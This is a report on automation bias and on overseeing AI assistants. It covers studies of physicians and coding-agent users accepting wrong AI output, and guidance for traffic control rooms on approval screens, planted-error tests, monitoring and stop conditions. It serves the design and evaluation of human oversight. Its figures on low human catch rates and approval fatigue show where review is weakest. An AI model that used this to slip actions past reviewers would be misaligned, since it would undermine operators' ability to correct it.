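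This study used GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o, which are all old models. Current models make fewer mistakes on such questions, but people are probably still about as likely to take a longer answer as a sign of knowledge.

### Physicians who received wrong advice

The closest thing to a direct test with professionals is a randomised trial run in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 and reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. In the trial, 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the cases. All the physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically.

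Physicians given sound recommendations put the correct diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for those given flawed ones. On a broader score for diagnostic reasoning, the two groups averaged 84.9% and 73.3%, respectively.

These averages include the three cases in which nobody received bad advice. If both groups did equally well on those, the second group got only about 62% of the flawed cases right, since 62 and 90.5 average about 76. On that assumption, the planted errors lowered the physicians' accuracy on the flawed cases by nearly 30 percentage points, or about 37 using the trial's adjusted difference. Only about 70% of participants consulted the chatbot, according to a summary in NEJM Clinician, so some of the bad advice went unread. The trial had no group without AI and none without the course, so it can't show whether the flawed advice was worse than no advice or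 whether the course helped.

#### When a citation makes a wrong answer look right

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) built an assistant called CORA that answers questions about skin disease and shows the textbook or guideline passages it used. Forty-six physicians answered 16 questions each. They first chose an answer alone, then saw CORA's answer, judged whether each passage supported it, and made a final choice. Comparing their first and final choices shows how often they changed their minds.

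The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with CORA, though some of the gain may come from having a second look at the question. In 48 of the 736 decisions, the physician was right at first and CORA was wrong. The physicians kept their answer in 31 of these cases and changed it in 17 (35%).

The citations seem to have strongly affected whether physicians accepted CORA's wrong answers. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases when they thought none of the cited passages supported CORA's, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one did. A passage can't really prove a wrong answer, so the passages they found supportive must have been about the right disease or drug without settling the question.

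These numbers are rough because there were so few cases. The true rate behind the 8 in 23 could be anywhere from about 17% to 53%. Chanda and colleagues also didn't assign good and bad citations at random. Perhaps the physicians were less sure of themselves on the harder questions, which made them both more impressed by the passages and more willing to switch. Either way, the physicians didn't reliably spot a wrong answer when it came with a source, even though the experiment made them read the source.

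In the published counts, CORA was wrong in 92 decisions and the physicians ended up with the right answer in 31 of them, a catch rate of roughly 34%. But in 44 of the other 61, the physicians had been wrong before they saw CORA's answer. More suspicion of CORA wouldn't have been enough in those cases, because the physicians also needed to know more about the disease.

#### Too little reliance

The physicians lost more correct answers by ignoring good advice than by following bad advice. In 171 decisions, CORA was right and the physician was initially wrong, and in 61 of these the physician kept the wrong answer. If the physicians had always accepted CORA's answer, their accuracy would have been 87.5%, about five percentage points higher than they achieved with its help. Medical Economics, a trade magazine, reports that highly trained experts have the strongest tendency to override algorithms.

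This is a fair argument for deferring to a good model in a quiz, where every mistake counts the same. In a control room, wrongly rejecting a good draft usually means a minute of retyping, while accepting a bad one may send an ambulance to the wrong side of a freeway. An agency may reasonably tolerate several needless rejections to prevent one such error. But if the good draft warns of a wrong-way driver, rejecting it could be just as serious.

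#### Experience and order

Wrong AI advice misled experienced physicians less than laypeople in a study of nearly 800 people published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department (DBMI), describes the results. Participants diagnosed skin conditions with an AI tool that explained its reasoning in plain language. These explanations raised laypeople's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when the AI was wrong. Primary care physicians' accuracy held steady even when a convincing explanation accompanied bad advice. Medical students were more easily swayed than the physicians.

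Physicians deferred to the AI more when they saw its suggestion before forming their own view. Morar's thesis found no significant effect of this order in ramp metering, so the evidence is mixed. In the CORA study, everyone answered before seeing CORA's advice, and the physicians still gave up a third of the correct answers that CORA contradicted.

In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, general cardiologists reported clinically significant hallucinations in 6.5% of the responses from AMIE, a medical language model. They usually identified the hallucinations, and their assessments contained fewer errors overall when they had AMIE's help. Because the cardiologists reported the hallucinations themselves, the 6.5% may leave out errors they didn't notice.

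Wrong predictions from an image model also rarely harmed pathologists' readings. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports that the displayed prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings, and that 12 readings met a strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong prediction. The model writes no explanations. The pathologists were looking at the tissue themselves, which may be the most useful part of the comparison because a traffic operator with a camera on the crash is in a similar position.

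### What approval rates show

People who supervise coding agents face the same choice as an operator supervising an agent on Mill Road, but far more often. Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, can ask the user's permission before it runs a command. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention after enough clicking.

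The 97% approval rate doesn't prove this by itself. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, 10 of them dangerous. A perfect reviewer rejects those 10 and approves 99%. A careless reviewer who rejects 30 at random approves 97%, which looks stricter, but on average catches only 0.3 of the 10 dangerous requests. The approval rate depends mostly on how many requests are safe, so nobody can calculate what share of the dangerous requests were caught without knowing which requests were dangerous.

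The requests that users see are also an unusual selection, because by June 2026 nearly half of the active users of the command-line version had written rules that approve some commands automatically. Many of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, which suggests they read plans more carefully than single commands, although a user can also reject a good plan because they'd rather do something else.

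#### A planted dangerous command

Anthropic had a research vendor measure how often people catch dangerous commands, using 1,053 paid testers who knew they were in a study but not what it measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced one permission request with an obviously dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

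An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands. The testers caught six of the 116 it missed. If this pattern holds elsewhere, a person who reviews only what the software lets through may catch very few additional errors, at least when both check for the same kind of error.

The catch rate in a control room may be higher than 13.6%. Anthropic had an interest in the result, because it published the figure to support replacing human approval with its automated check. The testers were also working on a practice project, where a deleted file would not have harmed them. Part of the decline over time may have occurred because people who approve quickly get through more requests. Still, such a low catch rate for an obvious danger shows how badly a confirmation step can fail when requests are frequent and nearly always harmless.

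#### Does approval rise with experience?

Experienced users approve fewer actions one by one because they more often turn on automatic approval. In a separate Anthropic study from February 2026, new users used full automatic approval in Claude Code in about 20% of sessions, The Decoder reports. The share rose to over 40% among users with at least 750 sessions, according to a summary on jc-aiwiki, a personal wiki.

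The same users also interrupted the agent more often, about 9% of the time compared with 5% for beginners. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes them as stepping in when something seems unusual. They may have moved from approving each step to watching the whole job, which can be a sensible use of attention. Neither figure shows how many mistakes they let through. Experienced users probably also set the agent different tasks, which may explain part of the change, rather than trust alone.

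### No trial in a control room yet

As of December 2026, no published trial seems to have measured how often air traffic controllers, rail dispatchers, plant operators or emergency call-takers accept wrong advice from a language model. Research in these jobs has mostly tested the models or used them for something else.

In a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Automatic Control With Human-Like Reasoning*, Andriuskevicius (2024) had language-model agents resolve conflicts between simulated aircraft. The best version solved all but one of 120 scenarios and explained its decisions in plain language. But the agents worked without human intervention, so the experiment doesn't show whether a controller would have noticed the one failure, or whether the explanation would have made the failed solution more convincing.

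*Empowering 9-1-1 Calltaking Training with Generative AI* (Chen and Ma, 2026) describes 1,120 practice sessions in which 190 people in emergency communications in Nashville used generative AI over six months, but the system gave no advice on real calls. A control room at CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, may provide better data. *Proposal of an AI-Based Support Assistant for the ALICE-FIT Detector Setup* (2025) describes a plan for operators to mark each suggestion as correct, partially correct or incorrect, and to report how far they trust the assistant. These marks would record only the errors that operators notice, so someone else would have to find the errors they miss.

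*ADMITBench* (2026) offers a way to test whether a model's advice follows an industrial plant's rules. The paper acknowledges that automation bias and alarm fatigue need separate studies with operators.

### From clinics and code to the control room

Operators differ from the people in these experiments in ways that could make them better or worse at catching errors.

Operators' training should help them with incident reports. An operator who has handled hundreds of crashes can compare a draft with those cases, like the experienced physicians in the *Nature Medicine* study. With a new timing plan, the same operator may be more like the laypeople, who treated the explanation as part of the evidence. General training about AI seems to protect less, given the results for the physicians in Pakistan after their 20-hour course.

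Time pressure makes the problem worse. The physicians in Pakistan had more than 12 minutes per case, and the online participants in the study with Theta spent about a minute or more on most questions. An operator may have 20 seconds and a caller on the line. The medical trials also don't reproduce the interruptions of a control room. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* points out that most randomised trials have used written cases or structured tasks, not advice that arrives while the physician is still gathering information.

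Operators also learn the outcomes of many of their decisions, which the physicians in the CORA study never did. If a tow truck arrives and finds nothing, the operator learns that the location was wrong. *Trustworthy AI* (2025), a study of air traffic control in the United Kingdom, found that controllers work safely with imperfect tools because they know where each tool tends to fail and how to work around those failures. *Interpersonal trust, institutional trust and trust in technology in Air Traffic Control* (2026) adds that controllers keep reassessing their tools and colleagues as they work. Road operators could learn an assistant's weaknesses in the same way, at least for errors that show up quickly.

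But feedback can also make an operator less careful. The radiologists saw ten correct suggestions before the first wrong one, while an operator might see several hundred good drafts before a wrong one. In most of these experiments, advice was also wrong much more often than any agency would tolerate, from about one time in eight with CORA to half the time with Theta. Rarer errors may be easier to miss, though the pathologists did well when about one prediction in 44 was wrong.

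The operator's biggest advantage is the camera, which provides evidence that doesn't depend on the assistant's text. The physicians using CORA could check its answer only against passages that CORA had chosen. The advantage shrinks if the operator doesn't look at the camera, just as most people didn't open the source links, or if the assistant picks the camera view. A picture of two damaged cars can seem to confirm a draft about two damaged cars, even if the camera is pointing at a different crash.

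## Designing, testing and monitoring the confirmation step

Whether an operator checks a draft against the right camera depends partly on how the agency has set up the approval. A formula shows what better checking is worth:

errors that get through = proposals × error rate × (1 − catch rate)

Suppose, for illustration, that an assistant submits 120 proposals (drafts or changes) a week for approval, 5% of them are wrong, and operators catch 70% of the wrong ones. Then 120 × 0.05 × 0.30 = 1.8 errors get through each week. If a better model is wrong 1% of the time but operators then catch only 30% of its errors, 120 × 0.01 × 0.70 = 0.84 get through. The model's error rate falls by four-fifths, but the number of errors that get through falls by only about half.

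A control room with very careful operators could even end up worse off. If they had caught 90% of the old model's errors, only 0.6 a week would have got through, fewer than 0.84.

### Why people check a better model less

People tend to miss things that are rare. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous cells in images of white blood cells. When 10% of the images showed a cancerous cell, the students missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells on average, although they knew the proportion in advance. They missed a smaller share when cancerous cells were more common. Reading a draft is a different task, so the figure won't carry over, but operators will probably also miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare.

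Even a perfectly sensible worker would spend less time checking a better model, according to a mathematical argument by Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*. The argument assumes that longer checking finds more errors, with diminishing returns, and that the worker stops when another minute costs more than it is expected to save. The best checking time is then

average time to find an error × ln(error rate ÷ threshold)

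The threshold is the error rate below which checking takes more time than it saves. It equals the average time to find an error, divided by the difference between the time lost by missing an error and the time taken to repair it. In Lijo's example, finding an error takes 5 minutes, repairing it takes 10, and missing it wastes 600, so the threshold is 5 ÷ 590, or about 0.85%.

This worker should check each draft for about 9 minutes if the model is wrong 5% of the time, but 50 seconds is enough if it is wrong 1% of the time. Either way, 0.85% of the drafts still contain an error after checking. The better model saves time, but the finished work doesn't improve until the model's error rate falls below the threshold.

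Making errors quicker to find improves the finished work. If finding an error took 2.5 minutes instead of 5, the threshold would fall to about 0.42%, and half as many errors would get through. This is a good reason to spend money on the approval screen as well as the model.

Lijo has tested parts of this theory on AI reviewers but not on people. One reviewer was told that the drafts' error rate was a tenth of its true value. It then checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief than when it had the true rate, and it let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs rather than none. People may react less drastically, but an agency should still tell its operators the error rate it has measured for each field, so that they don't have to rely only on a vendor's claim of 99% accuracy.

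### What the operator sees and does

The table shows how six changes to the approval step would apply to the Route 9 crash and the diversion onto Mill Road. The times are rough estimates, so an agency should time its own operators.

| Change | Example | Extra time per review |
|---|---|---|
| Judge before seeing the draft | Enter the direction and lane from the camera | 10–15 seconds |
| Confirm critical fields one by one | Direction, lane, injuries | About 10 seconds |
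| Link each claim to its source | "Right lane, caller, 17:42" | 5–10 seconds for each link opened |
| Show changes against the current plan | "Fifth Street green: 30 → 22 seconds" | None, and probably a saving |
| Limit the number of requests | No approval for moving a camera | A saving |
| Make rejecting as easy as accepting | Two equal buttons, no reason required | None |

#### Judging first

The evidence for having operators judge first is mixed, as the ramp-metering and skin-disease studies showed. A road agency can make this approach more useful by having the software compare the operator's answer with the assistant's. If the operator enters "right lane" from the camera and the draft has "left", the software highlights the difference so that the operator doesn't have to spot it. At 12 seconds each, entering a judgment first for all 120 proposals would take 24 minutes a week. The comparison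 doesn't help when the operator and the assistant both rely on the same mistaken caller, and this step takes too long for a warning about a wrong-way driver.

#### Critical fields and the right location

Li and colleagues recommend that operators confirm the critical fields of an incident and that software check locations against the agency's map. If confirming means ticking three boxes, operators may soon tick them without checking the fields. Choosing the direction from a list takes slightly longer than ticking "correct", but it requires the operator to supply the direction.

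Hospitals have a similar problem when a clinician enters an order for the wrong patient. This happens with fewer than one order in 1,000, so few clinicians watch for it. *Association of Display of Patient Photographs in the Electronic Health Record*, a study of more than 2.5 million orders, found significantly fewer of these errors when the screen displayed the patient's photograph, and ordering took no longer. At a children's hospital system, Rzewnicki, Kanvinde and colleagues (2024), in *Association of patient photographs and reduced retract-and-reorder events*, found that photographs were associated with 40% lower odds of an order being withdrawn and re-entered, a common sign of a wrong-patient error. Neither study assigned photographs at random, so other differences between the patients may explain part of the effect.

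The equivalent for a road is a camera picture beside the "Approve" button. The control-room software should choose the camera from the location in the draft, without involving the assistant. If the draft has the wrong exit, the operator will probably see a road with no crash on it.

#### Source links

Caltrans has built source links into both of its generative AI tools. According to Caltrans' *Generative AI for California's Transportation Network* (2026), Traffic Mobility Insights links each answer to the data and policy behind it, and the draft safety digests cite the department's standards. An engineer at a desk has time to follow these links, but an operator often doesn't, and even the participants in the Theta experiment mostly left source links unopened. An operator's screen should therefore quote the source directly below the claim, with no click needed.

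#### Changes against the current plan

A full timing plan for six signals can contain more than a hundred numbers, and the assistant may have changed eight of them. Showing only those eight, with the old values beside them, makes the review much shorter. Lijo's theory predicts that such a display will reduce errors and total time, but this is untested.

A display that lists only the changes hides what the assistant should have changed but didn't. If the plan needs an end time and the assistant leaves it out, the list still looks complete. The screen should show a few items whether or not they have changed, such as the end time, the pedestrian times and the list of signals affected.

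#### Fewer requests

If operators spend 20 seconds on each of the 120 proposals, reviewing them takes 40 minutes a week. If the agency stops asking them to confirm the 80 least harmful ones, they can spend a full minute on each of the other 40 in the same time. Operators might also be more alert with fewer requests, since the paid testers in Anthropic's study caught far fewer dangerous commands after 50 requests than at the start.

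Many assistants draft text that nobody needs. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) describes a New York health system whose software drafted a reply to every patient message, although 80% of the messages got no response. Staff used 19.4% of the drafts. A Dartmouth-led analysis of more than 146,000 conversations, reported in Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies* (2026), found that drafts often missed the clinical context and could add to editing work.

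*Beyond accuracy* (2026), a paper on testing AI in public services, points out that which proposals a person sees matters as much as who reviews them. Choosing them by type of action is safer than relying on the assistant's confidence. For example, a control room might send all lane closures to a person, but no camera movements.

#### Rejecting a draft

Accepting a draft usually takes one click. If rejecting it means giving a reason and then typing the message from scratch, the operator has a strong incentive to accept. Two equal buttons would be fairer, with "Reject" opening the normal form and keeping any fields the operator has already confirmed. In Morar's experiment, requiring a reason took extra time and did not improve accuracy. The agency can ask for reasons after the shift, though by then operators will have forgotten some of them.

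Greying out the "Approve" button for a few seconds probably won't help. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviews attempts to make people miss fewer rare targets in visual search. Neither forcing people to wait before answering nor showing them which parts of the picture they hadn't looked at yet solved the problem. In a control room, the delay would also hold up every correct warning.

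### Who confirms

Michigan's transport department has made expert oversight, rather than rubber-stamping, one of the four pillars of its internal AI policy, according to NOCoE's report on the June 2025 meeting. In a control room, a signal engineer has to review new timing plans, so the assistant shouldn't propose any in the evening if no engineer works then.

Polls at the same meeting suggest that few agencies had prepared their staff for this.

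| Question | Yes | In progress or soon | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does your organisation have an AI strategy? | 2 | 14 | 13 |
| Does it have a published AI policy? | 10 | 7 | 12 |
| Does it offer AI training? | 3 | 2 | 15 |

The 29 answers to the strategy question came from a meeting of 43 people from 28 agencies, so at least one agency answered more than once, although NOCoE treats the answers as 29 agencies. The attendees were also probably more interested in AI than most. When asked who would lead an AI project if it had to start immediately, 9 named operations or engineering staff, 5 named consultants, 4 named IT staff and 3 said it was unclear. An agency where this is unclear will also have trouble saying who may approve a timing plan.

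The polls are 18 months old, and more agencies may have a policy and a course by now, given the more practical discussion at NOCoE's follow-up meeting in May 2026. The Transportation Pooled Fund Program's *State DOT Council for Strategic AI Adoption* plans meetings between states and work on staff skills.

#### What to train

New Jersey's transport department started a basic AI course in May 2024. More than 100 people took part, including control-room staff and service patrol drivers. Such a course gives staff a common vocabulary, but judging by the physicians in Pakistan, it probably won't make them much better at catching errors.

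Practice on the assistant's real mistakes is more promising. In a field experiment by Epping and colleagues, 290 people on a medical image-labelling platform judged cell images, 20% of which were cancerous. Among these were other images for which people saw the right answer after judging them. When half of the images with feedback showed cancerous cells, rather than a fifth, people missed fewer cancerous cells in the images without feedback but raised more false alarms.

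An agency could hold training sessions in which half of the drafts are wrong. Afterwards, operators would probably catch more errors for a while, but also reject more good drafts. Those extra rejections are acceptable for lane closures but not for urgent warnings.

#### A second pair of eyes

Some control rooms already have a second check. In Iowa, supervisors review sign messages before the public sees them, according to *Transportation Management Center (TMC) Operator Performance*. If the operator and the supervisor each catch 70% of errors independently, together they catch 91%. But a supervisor who sees that an operator has approved a draft may only glance at it. If the supervisor then catches only 20% of the errors the operator missed, together they catch 76%, six percentage points more than the operator alone.

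The rule for resolving disagreements between reviewers also affects how many errors they stop. If two people each independently catch half of the wrong drafts, they stop 75% of them when either person can reject a draft, but only 25% when both must object. Epping and colleagues found that majority voting among seven people worsened results when targets were rarest, because most of the individuals missed them.

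Using another AI model to check a draft is cheaper than using a second person. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had several AI systems review them. The best system caught 71 and the worst 30, but together they caught 93. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions. Several models checking the same draft may therefore catch many more false statements than one, but someone still has to look for hazards the draft leaves out. Litvak didn't count false alarms, but operators who had to dismiss five for every real error would soon ignore the checker.

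### Testing before the assistant affects the road

Li and colleagues propose four stages of testing: replay of stored data, simulation under stress, shadow operation, and limited live use under supervision.

#### Replay

In a replay, the agency gives the assistant the records of past incidents and compares its drafts with what happened. The assistant should receive only what was available at the time. The final log entry for Route 9 contains the corrected milepost, so an assistant given that entry will look far more accurate than one given only the first phone call. The test should also include recent months and a district that nobody used to set up the system.

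Some agencies already have suitable records. In New York's Hudson Valley control room, supervisors review all major and intermediate incidents on the next shift, comparing time-stamped summaries with a response checklist. Unlike a raw log, those reviews show which entries were wrong.

A replay needs many cases to show that errors are rare. If the assistant gets all *n* drafts in a test right, the agency can be 95% confident only that the true error rate is below about 3 ÷ *n*. Showing that it is under Lijo's threshold of 0.85% takes 352 drafts, all checked and all correct. The result applies only to the type of draft tested, so 352 correct reports of stalled cars provide little evidence that the assistant will report chemical spills correctly.

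#### Simulation

Replay measures the assistant's error rate, but the catch rate depends on the operators, so measuring it requires a simulation. Operators work with the assistant while trainers phone in reports and start a second and third incident. Li and colleagues suggest including ambiguous place names, out-of-date records and missing camera feeds. Operators should also do the same tasks with the existing software, because people make mistakes without an assistant too.

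The comparison needs to cover both time and errors. Lijo divides the time saved per task by the increase in errors per task. The result is the break-even loss, the time lost per error at which the assistant stops being worthwhile. Suppose the assistant saves one minute per sign message, but one more message in every 100 is wrong. The break-even loss is then 1 ÷ 0.01 = 100 minutes per error. If a wrong message delays 500 drivers by two minutes each, they lose 1,000 minutes in total, so the assistant does more harm than good. This counts a driver's minute the same as an operator's, which an agency may want to change. If the assistant reduces errors as well as saving time, this calculation is unnecessary.

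#### Shadow operation

During shadow operation, the assistant runs on live data but its output does not affect the road. Operators work as usual, and someone later compares the assistant's drafts with the operators' actions. This stage reveals problems that may not show up in tests on stored data, such as a frozen feed or an answer that takes 40 seconds in the evening peak. It should last long enough to include bad weather, a stadium event and at least one network failure.

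The assistant isn't always wrong when its draft differs from the operator's entry, so somebody has to check those cases against recordings. They should also check some of the matching cases, because the draft and the entry may both be based on the same inaccurate call.

Shadow operation can't show how often operators would accept a wrong draft, because they aren't using the drafts. If operators can see the drafts on a side screen, they may start to copy them, which would make the comparison meaningless.

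#### Limited live use

The agency can then let operators use the assistant for a few types of message on one road, with a supervisor checking each message before it is posted. A report by the Louisiana Transportation Research Center also recommends starting with low-risk applications. The agency can alternate shifts with and without the assistant and compare them, as long as traffic is similar in both. The Traffic-R1 pilot didn't ensure that traffic was similar.

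If the vendor changes the model, including by retraining it on operators' corrections, the agency should repeat the replay tests before putting the new version into use. The new version may make fewer errors overall but still make a mistake that operators have not seen before.

### Planted errors

The catch rate is hard to measure in normal work because nobody knows how many errors were missed. A trainer can measure it by putting known errors into some drafts and counting how many the operators catch.

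Suppose operators catch 28 of 40 planted errors, or 70%. With so few errors, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 55% to 82%. In the control room with 120 proposals a week and a 5% error rate, between about 1.1 and 2.7 errors would therefore get through each week. With 280 caught out of 400, the interval would narrow to about 65–74%.

Results for particular kinds of error or for individual operators are even less certain. If ten of the 40 errors were omissions and operators caught three, the true detection rate for omissions could be anywhere from 11% to 60%. If eight operators were each shown five errors, one who caught all five and another who caught two might be equally good, so a test of this size can assess the approval step but not individual operators.

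#### What other professions have found

A study that planted errors in AI-drafted medical messages shows why asking people about a tool isn't enough. According to PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages with draft replies, four of which contained errors. The physicians caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors, Fox and colleagues report. They sent 35% to 45% of the wrong drafts unedited, and 75% of the physicians considered the drafts safe, according to the medical reference service epocrates. Medical Economics reports that all but one physician sent at least one reply containing an error.

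Reviewers can do much better when they have time. *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking in healthcare, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. In simulations with other systems, clinicians needed four and a half minutes on average to edit each note. Few operators could spend that long on a sign message.

Airports have used planted errors for years. Their X-ray machines sometimes add the image of a gun or bomb to a real bag, then notify the screener that it was a test. Under European Union rules, screeners at many airports who miss too many of these images must retrain and pass an exam before they return to work. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, found that screeners at one European airport detected 88% of the images. But when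 51 screeners rated a sample, 34% of the images looked wrong in some way. A gun might appear to pass through the heel of a shoe, or lie where no terrorist would hide it.

If screeners can recognise a test image because it looks odd, the 88% overstates how well they would find a real weapon. An error that a trainer invents for a traffic draft could be just as easy to recognise as a test. The agency can avoid this by reusing mistakes that the assistant made during replay, including omissions.

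#### Planted errors change what they measure

Planted errors also make people more alert. Becker and colleagues had 102 students look for a letter T among similar shapes. One display in ten contained a T, and the students got no feedback. When the researchers added 50 displays with a known T and pointed it out afterwards, the students found more of the other Ts, with few false alarms. Further experiments suggested that the benefit came mainly from making targets seem more common. The benefit was also largely limited to targets that resembled the planted ones.

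An agency that plants only wrong directions may therefore train operators to check directions without making them better at noticing that a draft omits a fuel spill. The measured catch rate will also somewhat overstate the rate after planting stops, because planting makes errors more common. If 120 drafts contain six real errors and the trainer adds six more drafts with planted ones, operators meet twice as many errors.

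Errors planted to test operators must never reach the road. The control-room software needs to give them a tag hidden from operators and block them after approval. The trainer should also use invented incidents, because changing a real draft could delay a real warning. Operators should know that the tests take place, but not when. If the results count against individuals, operators will have good reason to reject anything doubtful, and the catch rate will overstate how well the control room serves drivers.

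### What to monitor

Once the assistant is in regular use, most of the numbers that its software collects automatically are ambiguous.

| Measure | What it counts | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides | Proposals that operators reject | A low rate can mean good drafts or no reading |
| Corrections | Drafts that operators edit before approving | Most edits may be to the style |
| Review time | Seconds between seeing and approving a draft | A long review may be a phone call |
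| Near misses | Errors stopped or withdrawn before they do harm | A better reporting culture looks like a worse assistant |
| Skill without the tool | Speed and accuracy when working by hand | People try harder in a drill |

*Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) points out that counting how often people accept an AI's output can't separate considered reliance from blind compliance. A sudden change in how often operators override the AI is more informative than the rate itself. If the share of proposed lane closures that operators reject falls from 8% to 1% in a month and the model hasn't changed, the agency should run a planted-error test.

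It helps to count operators' changes to the direction, lane, location and injuries in a draft separately from all other edits, which the software can do if those facts are in fixed fields. A correction can also introduce an error, so some of the edited drafts need checking as well.

Short review times can reveal approvals given without reading the whole draft. A 60-word draft takes about 15 seconds to read, so an operator who approves it in three seconds can't have read it all. However, a 20-second approval doesn't prove that the operator looked at the camera feed.

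Hospitals look for near misses by searching their records for orders that a clinician cancels and soon enters again for another patient. This is one of the most common methods reviewed in *Automated search methods for identifying wrong patient order entry* (Garrod, Fox and Rutter, 2023). A control room could search for messages that an operator removes within two minutes and then posts on a different sign. The search doesn't depend on anyone filing a report, but it finds only the mistakes that the operator noticed.

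Participants in NOCoE's polls listed "knowledge loss" and over-reliance among their concerns. To check whether operators keep their skills, an agency can hold a short exercise every few months in which they handle incidents by hand, and compare the results with a test from before the assistant was introduced. Operators hired later have no earlier result, so they should spend their first weeks working without the assistant. The exercise also prepares all operators for assistant failures.

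Operators can over-rely on an assistant and still meet existing performance targets. Iowa expects each operator to score at least 97% for accuracy on required tasks, which makes sense when operators do the work themselves. But if an assistant writes the entries and is wrong 3% of the time, an operator who approves everything unread also scores 97%. If the assistant is wrong 5% of the time, an operator can reach the target while missing six out of ten errors. The same guide lists the number of messages posted per shift as a possible productivity measure, which would reward fast approval.

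#### Checking a sample

The best way to find errors missed at confirmation is to have someone compare a sample of approved drafts with the recordings. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, physicians checked 356 of 7,545 AI-written notes (4.7%) for false statements, omissions and other errors, and rated the harm each error could cause from 0 to 5.

Checking a similar share would give one control room too small a sample. Five per cent of 120 proposals a week is six. If an average of 1.8 of the 120 are wrong but are confirmed anyway, the sample will contain an error about once every 11 weeks. The agency could check more of the lane closures and timing changes and fewer of the routine log entries, or combine its results with those of other control rooms that use the same assistant.

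The reviewers also have to agree on what counts as an error. Audits of AI medical notes differ widely in the share of omissions they report, and *One note in three* (2026) points out that nobody can tell how much of the difference comes from the products rather than the reviewers' standards. A control room should decide beforehand, for example, whether leaving out a car's colour counts as an error.

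Control rooms would benefit from recording when each error is found. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) recommends this for AI companies that use AI in their own research, distinguishing errors found during review, after review but before use, and after use. If drivers report more errors while operators catch fewer, the confirmation step is getting weaker, even if the total number of errors stays the same.

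### When to stop

The agency should write down its conditions for stopping before live use begins, when nobody has yet got used to the time savings. Some events justify switching off the function at once:

- the assistant posts or changes something that nobody approved;
- the action on the road differs from the one on the approval screen;
- the assistant changes a pedestrian time, a yellow or an all-red;
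- the logs needed to reconstruct a decision are missing;
- the vendor has changed the model without telling the agency.

Any of these shows that a safeguard has failed, so the agency needn't wait for a second case.

A pause for ordinary errors should wait for an unusually high weekly count, because the number varies by chance. If an average of 1.8 errors get through each week, chance alone will produce three or more in about one week in four, but five or more in only about one week in 28. Five is therefore a reasonable trigger for a pause. An agency that finds only half of its errors should set the trigger lower. A single wrong message that sends traffic into a closed lane justifies a pause whatever the average.

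The agency can also set a minimum catch rate for planted errors, such as 60%. If operators caught 28 of 40 (70%), the interval would still extend down to 55%, so the agency couldn't yet be confident that they meet the standard. It could keep the supervisor's check in place and plant more errors. If operators caught only 15 of 40, even the top of the interval would be about 53%, and the agency should stop relying on their approval for that type of draft.

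A decline in operators' manual skills and a growing backlog of proposals are also reasons to pause. If proposals regularly wait ten minutes for approval, operators will approve them either too quickly or too late.

*Beyond accuracy* recommends recording who justifies the assessment of an AI system, who can scrutinise it and what triggers action. In a control room, the shift supervisor should be able to stop the assistant without asking the vendor or a manager, because a dangerous error may occur at night when neither is available. After a stop, operators go back to the normal forms and stored timing plans. Before the assistant returns, the agency should add the case that caused the stop to its replay test and run the whole test again.
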